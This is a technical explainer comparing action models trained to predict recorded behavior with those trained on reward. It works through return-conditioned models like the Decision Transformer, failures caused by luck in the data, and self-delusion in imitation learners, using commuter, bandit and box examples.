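# How Action Models Trained to Predict Behave Differently from Those Trained on Reward

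## Two ways to train a model that acts

An action model is a model whose outputs serve as actions, such as moves in a game, commands to a robot's motors, or the words of a reply. Engineers train these models in two main ways. They can collect records of what people or programs did and train the model to predict the next action. Or they can let the model act, score the results, and adjust it so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The score is called the reward, and the field that studies learning from it is called reinforcement learning. Both methods can produce a competent game player or a fluent chatbot. Large language models usually go through both in turn, so it is often unclear which one produced a given behavior.

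### A driver at a fork

Suppose a commuter reaches a fork every morning. River Road and Hill Road both lead to the office in 20 minutes. A traffic survey logged 1,000 trips past the fork, 700 on River Road and 300 on Hill Road.

The fork is the situation and the choice of road is the action. (Technical papers call the situation a state if it contains everything relevant to what happens next, and an observation or history if it may not.) A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Take River Road with probability 0.7" is a policy, and so is "always take Hill Road". If the reward is minus the number of minutes on the road, a 20-minute trip on River Road is logged as "fork, River Road, −20". A recorded sequence of observations, actions and rewards like this is called a trajectory. Its return is the total reward along it, or the total remaining reward if counted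 from a point partway through. Every trip in the survey has a return of −20.

A trajectory depends on the world as well as the policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the probability of a trajectory as the probability of the starting situation multiplied, at each step, by the probability that the policy chooses the action and the probability that the next situation follows from it. A driver who changes policy at the first fork therefore also changes which later forks come up. This makes no difference when there is only one fork, but it can make a large difference over a long drive or a long answer from a language model.

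### The two objectives

Prediction training looks for the model that minimizes the average of

−log p(recorded action | history),

taken over all the recorded actions. The loss is small where the model gave high probability to what the recorded agent did, and large where it gave low probability. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) gives this negative log-likelihood as the standard objective of supervised fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on example answers.

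Let q be the probability that the model gives to River Road. The survey then yields a loss of

L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

The slope of the loss, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7, where the loss is 0.611 with natural logarithms. An even split gives a loss of 0.693, and 99 percent confidence in River Road gives 1.389. Ruling out Hill Road altogether gives an infinite loss, because 300 drivers took it. The best predictor therefore reproduces the 70/30 split. This holds even if every driver in the survey always took the same road, because a model that doesn't know who is driving can only match the mixture.

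The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average of log P(x) − log Q(x) over outcomes x drawn from the distribution P. It is zero when P and Q agree, grows when Q gives little probability to outcomes that are common under P, and usually changes if P and Q are swapped. Prediction training minimizes this divergence, with the data as P and the model as Q. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average loss equals the divergence plus the entropy of the data, which measures how varied the data are and doesn't change with training. In the survey, the entropy is 0.611, and the even split has a divergence of 0.082 from the data.

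Reward training maximizes a different quantity, the expected return

J = average return over trajectories that the model's own policy produces.

For the fork, J(q) = q × (−20) + (1 − q) × (−20) = −20 for every q. A model that always takes River Road, one that always takes Hill Road, and the 70/30 predictor all reach the maximum.

Which of these a training run reaches depends on where it started and on the algorithm. Policy-gradient methods, the most direct kind, raise or lower the probability of each sampled action in proportion to its return minus a baseline, typically the average return. At the fork that difference is always zero, so a model that began at 50/50 stays there. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves a general version for rewards that only mark success or failure. Under suitable conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the fully successful policy closest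 to the starting one in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The theorem describes idealized training, so the result isn't guaranteed for a large network. The paper also includes a small test structured like the two roads, in which a network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity. The network trained on prediction had to match one arbitrary distribution over the correct answers, while the one trained on reward could settle on any such distribution.

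If roadworks add five minutes to Hill Road and the drivers keep to their habits, the prediction loss does not change, because it does not include travel time. Its optimum remains 70/30, with an average trip of 21.5 minutes. The expected return becomes −25 + 5q, which is highest at q = 1. Under reward training, the only optimal policy is now to always take the other road, although 30 percent of the recorded drivers took Hill Road.

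### The main families

Behavior cloning is the simplest use of prediction. Engineers train a model to predict a demonstrator's action from the situation, and the model then takes the action it predicts. The method comes from research on imitation, and *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces it to work by Bain and Sammut in 1995. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that it assumes the demonstrator was an expert. A return-conditioned model keeps the prediction loss but also receives the return as an input, so a user can later ask for actions that go with a high return. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) treats these models as a single class and contrasts them with methods that estimate values.

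Offline reinforcement learning trains a model on a fixed dataset, whereas in online training the model keeps interacting with its environment and collecting new experience. A value-based offline method uses the dataset to estimate the return that each action leads to, then picks the action with the highest estimate. From the roadworks logs, it would choose River Road every time. Its estimates for actions missing from the logs are guesses, however, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains how taking the maximum selects guesses that are too high and then compounds the error from step to step. Conservative Q-learning, a common remedy, lowers the estimates for actions with little support in the data.

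Online policy-gradient methods run the current policy, collect its trajectories, update the policy, and run it again. They learn from on-policy data, which is data produced by the model being trained. Levine and colleagues place methods with a replay buffer between this approach and training on a fixed dataset. The buffer is a growing store of experience from all earlier versions of the policy.

Language models fit the same scheme. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and the whole response as the trajectory. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text and produces a base model. In the pipeline that Rawat describes, developers then fine-tune the base model on demonstrations, and then train it on reward with a penalty for moving far from the fine-tuned version.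 The reward may come from a second model that has learned human preferences, or from an automatic check that an answer is correct.

| Family | Objective | Who produced the data | Desired return as an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Prediction | Demonstrators | No |
| Return-conditioned model | Prediction | Recorded agents, often of mixed skill | Yes |
| Value-based offline method | Return | Recorded agents, often of mixed skill | No |
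| Online policy gradient | Return | The current model | No |
| Base language model | Prediction | Writers of the text | No, though a prompt can describe an outcome |
| Language model in reward training | Reward, usually with a penalty for drift | The current model | No, though a prompt can describe an outcome |

### Objective, data source and conditioning

The usual experiment compares a cloned model with a policy-gradient model, or a chatbot after supervised fine-tuning with the same chatbot after reward training. The models in each pair differ in two columns of the table, because the second is trained on reward and also practices on its own behavior. If the reward-trained model is more robust, less varied, or more persistent in reaching some outcome, researchers cannot tell from the experiment alone whether the reward or the practice was responsible. Comparisons with return-conditioned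 models add another difference, since those models have an input that a plain clone lacks.

Zhao and colleagues warn that "on-policy" and "online" mean different things. "On-policy" describes whose trajectories the model learns from, while "online" describes whether new experience keeps coming in. If a model trains for a long time on a fixed set of answers it wrote at the outset, the data start out on-policy but become less so as the model changes.

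Rawat varies only the training objective, in a simulated shop that has 30 perishable items to price over 20 periods. Every method learned from the same 500 recorded episodes. Behavior cloning, which predicts the recorded actions, earned 96.8 percent of the best possible return. Three value-based methods with safeguards against overestimation earned about 92 percent, and one without safeguards earned 24.7 percent. Prediction did best because the recorded pricing was already close to optimal, which left little for a return objective to improve, so the ranking should not carry over to records of poor pricing.

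In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) tested conditioning in a closely matched comparison, training the same network on recorded Atari play with and without the return as an input. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, adding the return raised the score from 138.9 to 267.5 in Breakout and from 85.2 to 106.1 in Pong. It made no clear difference in Qbert (17.3 without, 15.4 with). These scores are averages over three runs, which varied widely. Conditioning also doesn't require a particular source of data. *RvS* (2021) notes that some earlier conditional cloning methods collected new data during training, while others used only a fixed set.

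The source of the data has been tested most carefully. Language models tend to lose old abilities when they learn a new task, and several groups found that reward training causes less of this forgetting than supervised fine-tuning does. The tests indicate that this difference comes from the source of the data rather than the reward. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on science questions in four ways, varying whether the answers came from the model itself or from outside, and whether training also made wrong answers less likely. Both methods that used the model's own answers preserved old skills well, and both that used outside answers did worse. Training against wrong answers made little difference.

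In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the reward method separately. Removing the penalty for drift changed little, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. They also replaced GRPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm, with a simpler one that doesn't score answers relative to each other. This mostly affected how much the model learned. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on an arithmetic puzzle, supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers raised its puzzle score by 25.5 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 36.4. The model gained 7.5 points on the puzzle with the simpler reward method and 60.4 with GRPO, with no loss on other tasks in either case. Supervised training could come close to this retention if the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass and trained on the correct ones. Answers written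 once, before training began, were not enough. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) similarly attributes the gains from training models to reason briefly mainly to continual resampling from the current model.

An older result about imitation suggests the same thing. Levine and colleagues compare two learners trained to predict perfect action labels, one in situations the demonstrators encountered and the other in situations it encounters itself. Over a task of H steps, the best guaranteed limit on the number of mistakes grows with H² for the first learner and with H for the second.

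In the forgetting experiments, a model that trains only on its own correct answers minimizes a prediction loss, but the judgment of which answers are correct acts as a reward. Shenfeld and colleagues list this procedure among the reward methods because sampling from the current model and fine-tuning on the successes is the same update as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Identifying the objective therefore requires knowing how the data was produced as well as the loss formula. "Prediction-trained" is best kept for models that learn from a fixed set of recorded actions, since retraining a predictor on its own successes is partly reward training.

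## Asking a predictor for a high score

A model cloned from the traffic survey takes Hill Road 30 percent of the time, with or without roadworks, and its user cannot ask for a faster trip. A return-conditioned model lets the user ask for one. Such requests work well in some environments and fail badly in others, depending mainly on how much of the recorded return was due to luck.

### The Decision Transformer

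The best-known return-conditioned model is the Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues built on the architecture of the GPT language models. Its training data are recorded trajectories with rewards. For each step of a trajectory, a program adds up the rewards from that step to the end. This sum is the return-to-go, R. If the rewards were 0, 3 and 2, the returns-to-go are 5, 5 and 2. The program then lays out the trajectory as a sequence,

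R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, R₃, s₃, a₃, …

where s is the state and a is the action. The network reads the most recent part of this sequence (30 steps for most of the Atari games, 50 for Pong) and cannot look ahead. When it reaches a state, it has already seen the return-to-go for that step but not the action, which it has to predict. For discrete actions, the loss is the same negative log-likelihood that trains a clone. For continuous actions, such as motor commands, it is the squared error. Chen and colleagues also tried training the network to predict states and returns, but this did not improve performance.

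During use, there are no recorded future rewards to add up, so the user chooses a target return. Suppose the target is 5. The network receives this number and the starting state, and produces an action. The environment responds with a reward and a new state. If the reward is 3, the program subtracts it from the target and enters 2 as the next return-to-go. The cycle repeats until the episode ends. Reward is therefore used only to label the training data and to update the target during use. Training never makes an action more likely in response to the model trying it and doing well.

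The idea goes back to upside-down reinforcement learning, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2019. Ordinary reinforcement learning often predicts returns from actions, whereas the upside-down version predicts actions from a command that specifies a desired outcome and a time limit. It then collects new trajectories with the trained model and trains again. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) describes the Decision Transformer as essentially one round of this process on a fixed dataset.

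Chen and colleagues used a game with three rooms, in which an agent earns a reward at a door in the last room only if it picked up a key in the first. The training data were 10,000 trajectories of random actions, which reached the reward 3.1 percent of the time. After one round of training, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for plain cloning and 13.3 percent for Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a cautious value-based method. On a simulated hopping robot, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0 when all reward arrived at the end of the episode, while the Decision Transformer's stayed at about 107. On Atari, the Decision Transformer beat CQL's score of 211.1 in Breakout but fell slightly short of its 111.9 in Pong and far short of its 104.2 in Qbert.

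In the key game, cloning only the successful trajectories succeeded 95.1 percent of the time, as well as the Decision Transformer did. On the robot datasets, cloning the highest-return 10 percent of the data also matched it on average. In these cases, asking for a high return did much the same thing as discarding the low-return data before training. The two approaches differ when data are scarce. On a small Atari dataset, cloning the top 10 percent scored 28.5 in Breakout, about a tenth of the Decision Transformer's score, probably because it discarded many examples that the Decision Transformer could still learn from.

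### What the model computes

Let β(a | s) be the probability that the recorded agents took action a in state s, and let g be the return that followed. A clone matches the overall frequencies in the data, and a return-conditioned model does the same for each return separately. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it learns P(a | s, g), the frequency of each action among the recorded cases that had state s and return g. By Bayes' rule,

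π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

Brandfonbrener and colleagues base their analysis of return conditioning on this formula. It starts with how often the recorded agents took each action, then raises the probability of actions that were followed by the requested return more often than average and lowers the probability of the others. The denominator is the same for every action and makes the probabilities sum to one.

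With the roadworks in place, every River Road trip takes 20 minutes and every Hill Road trip takes 25. If the user asks for a return of −20, the formula gives River Road a probability of 0.7 × 1 / 0.7 = 1 and Hill Road a probability of zero, so the model now always takes the faster road.

Suppose instead that Hill Road is unpredictable, taking 15 minutes on half of all mornings and 45 on the other half, for an average of 30. River Road still takes 20. A user asks for a return of −15. Only Hill Road trips ever achieved that, so the model takes Hill Road every morning and averages 30 minutes. The drivers in the survey averaged 23, as a plain clone would, so asking for a better score made the result worse.

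The formula describes what drivers did on the mornings when the trip was fast. To save time, the user needs to know the average trip time for each road. Both lead to the same choice when each road has a fixed travel time, but they can lead to different choices when travel times vary.

### Luck in the data

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem with a game that has one decision and three actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. One gamble gives 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. The other gamble has a lower average and never gives exactly 1. In the data, the agent chose each action a third of the time.

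Suppose the user asks for a return of 1. The safe action produced it every time and the first gamble half the time, so the overall probability of a return of 1 is 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2. The formula then gives

- safe action: (1/3 × 1) / (1/2) = 2/3
- first gamble: (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1/3
- second gamble: 0

The model averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17, although it could have got the requested 1 with certainty. More data cannot help, since the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount. Conditioning on a return of 1 excludes all the lost bets, so the gamble appears to win every time. This mistake is closely related to self-delusion, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about hidden facts.

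Paster and colleagues tested the problem in three games. The first was the gambling game. The second was Connect Four against an opponent that played perfectly except that it had a 20 percent chance of failing to block in the rightmost column. Half of the training games came from a strong player, and half from one that dropped every piece into the rightmost column. The third was a short version of 2048, a sliding puzzle in which new tiles appear at random and the player wins by making a tile worth 128. The highest possible average score is 1 in all three games.

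| Game | Return conditioning (Decision Transformer) | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

On these figures, return conditioning beat CQL at Connect Four, so the value-based method does not always do better in a random environment. But the return-conditioned model's 0.80 is doubtful. Paster and colleagues also write that the model could not average more than 0.2 at Connect Four, which corresponds to winning 60 percent of games, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. Either score would put the model well below CQL. The 2048 results are more consistent. The return-conditioned model scored about 0.57 with both kinds of network, and increasing its training data from 5 percent of the dataset to all 5 million frames made no difference.

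### Conditioning on averages

ESPER, the method that did best in these tests, still trains a model to predict actions from a requested number, but it labels each trajectory with the average return of trajectories that show similar behavior rather than with its own return. In the gambling game, winning and losing bets both get the label −2.5. Only the safe action gets the label 1, so a request for 1 always produces that action.

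Grouping trajectories by behavior without also grouping them by luck is difficult. ESPER addresses this in the first of its three phases, where a network assigns each trajectory to a cluster. The network's loss favors clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes clusters that help a second network predict what the environment does next. It therefore penalizes a cluster containing only winning bets, because knowing that a bet belongs to that cluster reveals the outcome. In the second phase, another network estimates the average return in each cluster. In the third, a standard Decision Transformer learns to predict actions from the state and this average.

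Paster and colleagues justify the method with a theorem about models that have learned the recorded action frequencies perfectly and can see the full history. Such a model reliably achieves a requested outcome exactly when knowing that the outcome will occur does not change the probability of any next state, given the history so far. The return in the gambling game fails this condition because a return of 1 implies that the bet won. In a deterministic environment, every return meets it because the history already determines the next state. Each trajectory can then form its own cluster, and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning.

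ESPER needs a network that predicts the environment reasonably well, which may be hard to obtain for complicated environments. Training two networks against each other is also sensitive to the settings, and the resulting clusters vary from run to run. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023) introduces UNREST, a driving system that avoids predicting the environment. A car that turns in front of another vehicle may get through safely or not, depending on whether the other driver is cautious or aggressive. UNREST estimates how much each new observation changes the predicted return. A large change indicates that the outcome depended on something other than the car's decision. In those stretches, the model ignores the return and imitates the recorded expert. Elsewhere, it conditions only on the reward up to the next uncertain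 stretch. In a driving simulator, UNREST's driving score was 5.2 percentage points higher than those of strong alternatives on familiar routes and 6.5 points higher on new ones.

### When a request is met

How little randomness is enough for ordinary return conditioning to work? Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a bound for episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

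- From every starting state, the recorded agents obtained the target return with probability at least α. This is the return-coverage condition.
- For every state and action, the reward and the next state follow a fixed rule, except with probability at most ε. The starting state itself may be random.
- The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step, as it does in the Decision Transformer.

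With unlimited data, the gap between the average target and the return that the model actually earns on average is then at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

If the environment is fully deterministic, ε is zero and the model gets the return the user asks for. If the user also asks for the best achievable return from each starting state, the model is optimal.

The bound grows quickly as targets get rarer and episodes get longer. Suppose an episode has 10 steps and a highest possible return of 10, and the environment departs from its usual behavior once in a thousand steps. If one recorded trajectory in ten reached the target, the model falls short by at most 1.2. If only one in a hundred did, the bound is 10.2, which exceeds the highest possible return and so guarantees nothing. The highest returns are often rare in the data, so asking for a higher return tends to weaken the guarantee. These are worst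 cases, and a particular model may do much better. But the theorem's dependence on ε and α cannot be improved by more than a constant factor, because Brandfonbrener and colleagues found problems in which the shortfall is that large.

A user who knows about the danger can sometimes avoid it by choosing a lower target. At the unpredictable fork, asking for −20 instead of −15 makes the model take River Road every time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also constructed a case in which no target works. When the probability in their example is set to 1 percent, the good action yields a reward of 1 in 99 percent of cases, the bad action does so in 1 percent, and the reward is otherwise 0. The recorded agents chose the good action only 1 percent of the time.

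A request for 1 gives the good action a weight of 0.01 × 0.99 and the bad action a weight of 0.99 × 0.01. The weights are equal, so the model chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average. The only other return in the data is 0, and requesting it makes the model choose the bad action almost every time. A method that estimates each action's average payoff would find the good action and earn 0.99 on average. The formula cannot do this because it multiplies an action's chance of yielding the requested return by how often the recorded agents chose that action. The good action is 99 times as likely to return 1, but the agents chose the bad action 99 times as often.

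Value-based methods don't need a nearly deterministic environment or a well-chosen target return. In some deterministic problems, they can also succeed with exponentially less data than return conditioning would need. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that return conditioning may fail when a high return requires stitching together parts of different trajectories.

### Conditioning on success

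The model in the last example was far from optimal, but it earned 0.5, while the recorded agents earned about 0.02 on average. This improvement is an instance of a general result. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that when every trajectory either succeeds or fails, exactly imitating the actions taken in the successful ones never lowers the success rate. To a first approximation, such imitation also makes the largest improvement possible within a certain distance of the recorded policy. The measure of distance heavily penalizes shifts toward actions that were rare in the data.

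The improvement depends on how much the choice of action matters. For a single decision, the relative gain in the success rate is (σ/μ)², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the actions' success rates, weighted by how often the recorded agents chose each action. Suppose one slot machine wins 49.5 percent of the time and another 50.5 percent, and the recorded player used them equally. Although the data clearly show which machine is better, conditioning on a win makes the model choose it only 50.5 percent of the time. The model's success rate rises from 50 percent to 50.005 percent, which is 1 percent of the gain it would get by always choosing the better machine.

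Asking for a fast trip at the fork made the average worse because that request defined success differently. A request for −15 counts a 20-minute trip and a 45-minute trip as equal failures, although the user cares about the difference. Russo describes a definition that reflects this difference. It rescales the returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each trajectory a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. At the fork, a 15-minute trip always counts as a success, a 20-minute trip does five times out of six, and a 45-minute trip never does. A model that conditions on these successes takes River Road about 80 percent of the time, up from 70, and its average trip falls from 23 minutes to about 22.

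Engineers often use a cutoff instead and imitate every trajectory whose return exceeds it. Russo shows that a cutoff can be better or worse than the faithful labels, depending on where it is set. In his example, one of 100 slot machines reliably pays close to 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but usually pay almost nothing or almost 1. The recorded player used all of them equally. With the faithful labels, the probability of choosing the reliable machine rises only from 1 percent to 1.8 percent.

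In this setup, a cutoff of 0.8 is a good test of quality, because the reliable machine exceeds it 92 percent of the time and a typical volatile machine 30 percent. A cutoff of 0.99 favors the volatile machine, which exceeds it 6.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for the reliable one. With that cutoff, the model shifts toward the volatile machines and does worse than the recorded player. As Russo puts it, a policy that imitates the actions of lucky trajectories "cannot re-create the luck". However, his results concern exact conditioning and do not show how far a large network trained on limited data departs from it.

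### Targets outside the data

If no recorded agent obtained the requested return, both P(g | s, a) and P(g | s) are zero, and the formula is undefined. A trained network will still produce an action, which depends on how the network extends patterns in its training data to a return that does not appear there.

Chen and colleagues varied the target return widely and found that the return the Decision Transformer achieved usually tracked it. In Pong and some of the robot tasks, the two matched almost exactly. They also set targets above the highest return in the data and reported that the model could sometimes extrapolate, as in the Atari game Seaquest.

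*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* tests such targets on a simulated walking robot, using the Decision Transformer and a simpler network from the *RvS* work that receives only the current state and the average reward wanted per remaining step. When most of the training data had low returns, the simpler network did best with targets near the highest return in the data, and its performance dropped steeply beyond that. It did not drop steeply when the network was trained on better data, and the Decision Transformer's performance did not drop steeply on any of the three datasets.

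The Decision Transformer apparently stays stable when given impossible targets because it ignores them, not because it has learned a general relation between actions and returns. The target and the state are separate tokens in its input, so the network can disregard the target and still predict actions well. When the two were merged into a single token to test this, performance followed the target closely and fell quickly once the target left the range of the data. Ignoring an impossible target is safer than failing, but the user still doesn't receive the return they asked for.

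The same paper describes two changes to training that made the simple network more reliable. The first gave more weight to trajectories with high returns. The second sometimes raised the return labels of the best trajectories above any return in the data but left their actions unchanged, which teaches the network to act as the best recorded agents did when the target is too high. Together, the changes improved the simple network's performance by 18 percent and the Decision Transformer's by 8 percent.

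Another approach is to choose the target automatically, so that it stays within the data. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) describes how an earlier system, the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, does this. The model predicts which returns are likely from the current situation, and a formula gives extra weight to high ones. The target is sampled from these weighted predictions, which favor returns that are both high and plausible. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) estimates the best return that the data support and uses it as the target. For random environments, its guarantee requires that this estimate be accurate and that small errors in the target not change the model's policy much.

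LinkedIn uses learned targets in a system that decides whether to send a notification. According to *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the usual subtraction of rewards doesn't work there because a user may click on a notification only after the system has made its next decision. Instead, the Decision Transformer predicts the distribution of future returns at each step, and the engineers request a return around the 70th percentile. In one-week tests on 2 percent of users, it produced 0.72 percent more sessions than the CQL system it was meant to replace, with 1.68 percent fewer notifications. The comparison somewhat favors the Decision Transformer, which received much richer information about users. The engineers tried to give CQL the same information, but its training became unstable.

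### Random environments in recent work

Requesting a return that is common in the data can still favor luck over good decisions. At the unpredictable fork, −15 is a common return but the wrong one to request. Randomness alone does not make return conditioning fail, however. LinkedIn's users are also unpredictable, yet raising the requested quantile for clicks consistently raised the actual click rate. The harm depends on whether the high returns in the data came mostly from good decisions or from decisions whose outcomes vary widely.

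Upside-down reinforcement learning and related methods repeatedly collect new data and retrain. In his original proposal, Schmidhuber recognized that conditioning on actual returns is sound only in deterministic environments, and suggested using expected returns elsewhere. Many researchers used actual returns anyway, partly because they regarded their test environments as almost deterministic. A 2025 mathematical analysis by Štrupl and colleagues largely supports this choice. If an environment is close enough to a deterministic one, the methods come close to optimal behavior after a finite number of rounds and, under additional conditions, in the long run. A version that always keeps some random exploration doesn't need those conditions.

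The analysis includes an environment further from determinism in which the probability of reaching the goal jumps when the transition probabilities change by an arbitrarily small amount. An engineer who tests a model in a slightly inaccurate simulator could therefore misjudge how well it will perform in the real system. The proofs cover environments with a finite number of states and ignore the errors of neural networks, so they do not show how often such jumps occur in practice.

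*Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (2026) compares the methods in a simulated mobile network whose users move at random. Random movement made offline learning harder in general, but it hurt the models that condition on returns more than it hurt CQL, which scored higher in this setting. The study links the difference to lucky returns in the training data. A mediocre decision can get a high return because of how users happened to move, and a model that imitates high-return trajectories learns to repeat that decision.

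## When a model takes its own actions as evidence

The bad choices in the last section came from luck, which none of the recorded agents could foresee. A different problem arises when the agents knew something the records leave out. Suppose Hill Road takes 15 minutes on 30 percent of mornings and 45 minutes on the rest, and the radio announces which kind of morning it is. Drivers take Hill Road when it is fast and otherwise take River Road, which always takes 20 minutes. The survey again logs 700 trips on River Road and 300 on Hill Road, with an overall average of 18.5 minutes, but it doesn't log what the radio announced.

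A clone without access to the radio takes Hill Road on a random 30 percent of mornings and averages 24.8 minutes. If it also learns to predict travel times, those predictions go wrong too. Every Hill Road trip in the survey took 15 minutes, so after turning onto Hill Road the model predicts a fast trip with certainty. A recorded driver's turn was good evidence of a clear road because the driver was responding to the radio, but the model's turn came from a random draw and is no evidence about the road. This error is called self-delusion, which means treating one's own sampled action as evidence about hidden facts that a demonstrator would have known.

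### A prize and a frog

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) reduce the problem to two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, which is equally likely to be either one. An expert who knows θ opens that box. The records contain the expert's action a (which box) and the outcome o (what was inside), but not θ.

A model trained on these records predicts the expert accurately. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. After the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert always finds the prize.

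Now the model has to choose. It samples from its own prediction, so it opens each box half the time. Suppose it draws box 1 and then updates on that action as it would on the expert's. By Bayes' rule,

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1,

and therefore P(prize | a = 1) = 1. If it had drawn box 2, it would have been just as certain of finding the prize there. In reality, half of its choices reveal a frog.

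The correct calculation treats the action as an intervention, an action set from outside the process that normally produces it. In the records, that process was an informed choice. Here a random draw replaces it, and the draw doesn't depend on where the prize is. The probability of each location therefore stays at 1/2, and

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.

The location θ is a hidden confounder, meaning an unrecorded factor that influences both the action and the outcome. Once the model has also seen an outcome, the two ways of updating on the whole history are

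P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "equal, after scaling so that the probabilities sum to 1". The second line lacks the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken this action if θ were the truth. An agent can learn about hidden facts from the results of its action, but not from having taken it.

The two formulas agree if the model sees θ before acting, because the action then gives no further information about θ. They would also agree if causation ran the other way and opening a box determined where the prize was. Choosing between the formulas therefore requires knowing what causes what, which a table of recorded frequencies does not show. As Ortega and colleagues point out, standard reinforcement learning avoids the question by treating the action as an outside choice rather than another random variable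 to explain, which leads to the second formula.

### Repeated choices

With two boxes and one choice, the false certainty comes too late to do any damage. It matters when the model has to act again. Ortega and colleagues show this with five slot machines, a setup known as a five-armed bandit. The best machine pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. A somewhat careless expert knows which machine is best, but plays it only 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. A model that doesn't know the best machine then imitates this expert for 20 rounds, using one formula or the other. Numbering the best machine 1, the choices in three runs of each were:

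| Run | Past actions treated as evidence | Past actions treated as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34333 33333 33333 33333 | 14431 11531 11411 11111 |
| 2 | 21212 11111 11111 11111 | 54534 53323 11155 11111 |
| 3 | 55222 25241 22222 22225 | 21115 45414 51111 14111 |

When the model treated its past actions as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In the first run, it kept playing machine 3 although that machine paid out only five times in 20 rounds. When it treated them as interventions instead, it found the best machine in all three runs.

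The three runs are only an illustration, but the pattern follows from the arithmetic. The expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 when it is the best machine as when it is not (60 percent against 10). A loss on machine 3 is a third as likely when it is the best (25 percent against 75). A model that counts both the play and the loss as evidence doubles the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine (6 × 1/3 = 2). Its chance of playing machine 3 again therefore rises from 20 percent to about 27, even though it lost. A model that counts only the loss lowers that chance to about 14 percent.

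The correct procedure is equivalent to Thompson sampling, a method for balancing exploration against using what is already known. In each round, the model draws one hypothesis about which machine is best, in proportion to its current probability, and acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true. While the evidence is weak, the draws vary, so the model tries different machines.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) calls the locking-on a "latching effect" and finds that it can appear abruptly. In some settings, an imitator trained only on recorded data picks a random arm and repeats it indefinitely, while one trained on its own experience matches the expert. Whether this happens depends on how informative the feedback is, and small changes in the problem can cause or prevent it. The recorded-data imitator is less likely to latch when the expert makes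 more errors. The slot machine arithmetic suggests that this is because an error-prone expert's choices are weaker evidence, so the feedback can more easily outweigh them.

Asking a model for a high return can cause the same mistake. Ortega and colleagues note that choosing a goal is itself an action, and conditioning on it as an observation produces false information about θ. In the survey with the radio, 15-minute trips occurred only on clear mornings. A model asked for a return of −15 therefore acts as if every morning were clear. It takes Hill Road every day, and its trips average 36 minutes.

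### Counterfactual teaching

If an expert is available during training, engineers can prevent self-delusion with a method that Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching. The procedure for each step is as follows:

1. The expert sees the hidden fact. The model sees only the history.
2. The model predicts the expert's next action, then samples an action of its own from that prediction.
3. The model's action goes into the history, and the environment responds to it.
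4. The expert reveals what it would have done at that point. This choice is the target of the usual prediction loss.

Training uses the expert's choice only to compute the loss and never adds it to the history. The method is counterfactual because the model learns from an action that nobody took. The model is still trained on real outcomes to predict what the environment does next.

This works because the history now contains actions that the model chose without knowing the hidden fact. Those actions carry no information about the fact, so a model that treats them as evidence predicts the expert's actions badly and has a higher loss. With enough training and a flexible enough network, the model learns the probability of the expert's action given do(past actions) and the observed outcomes.

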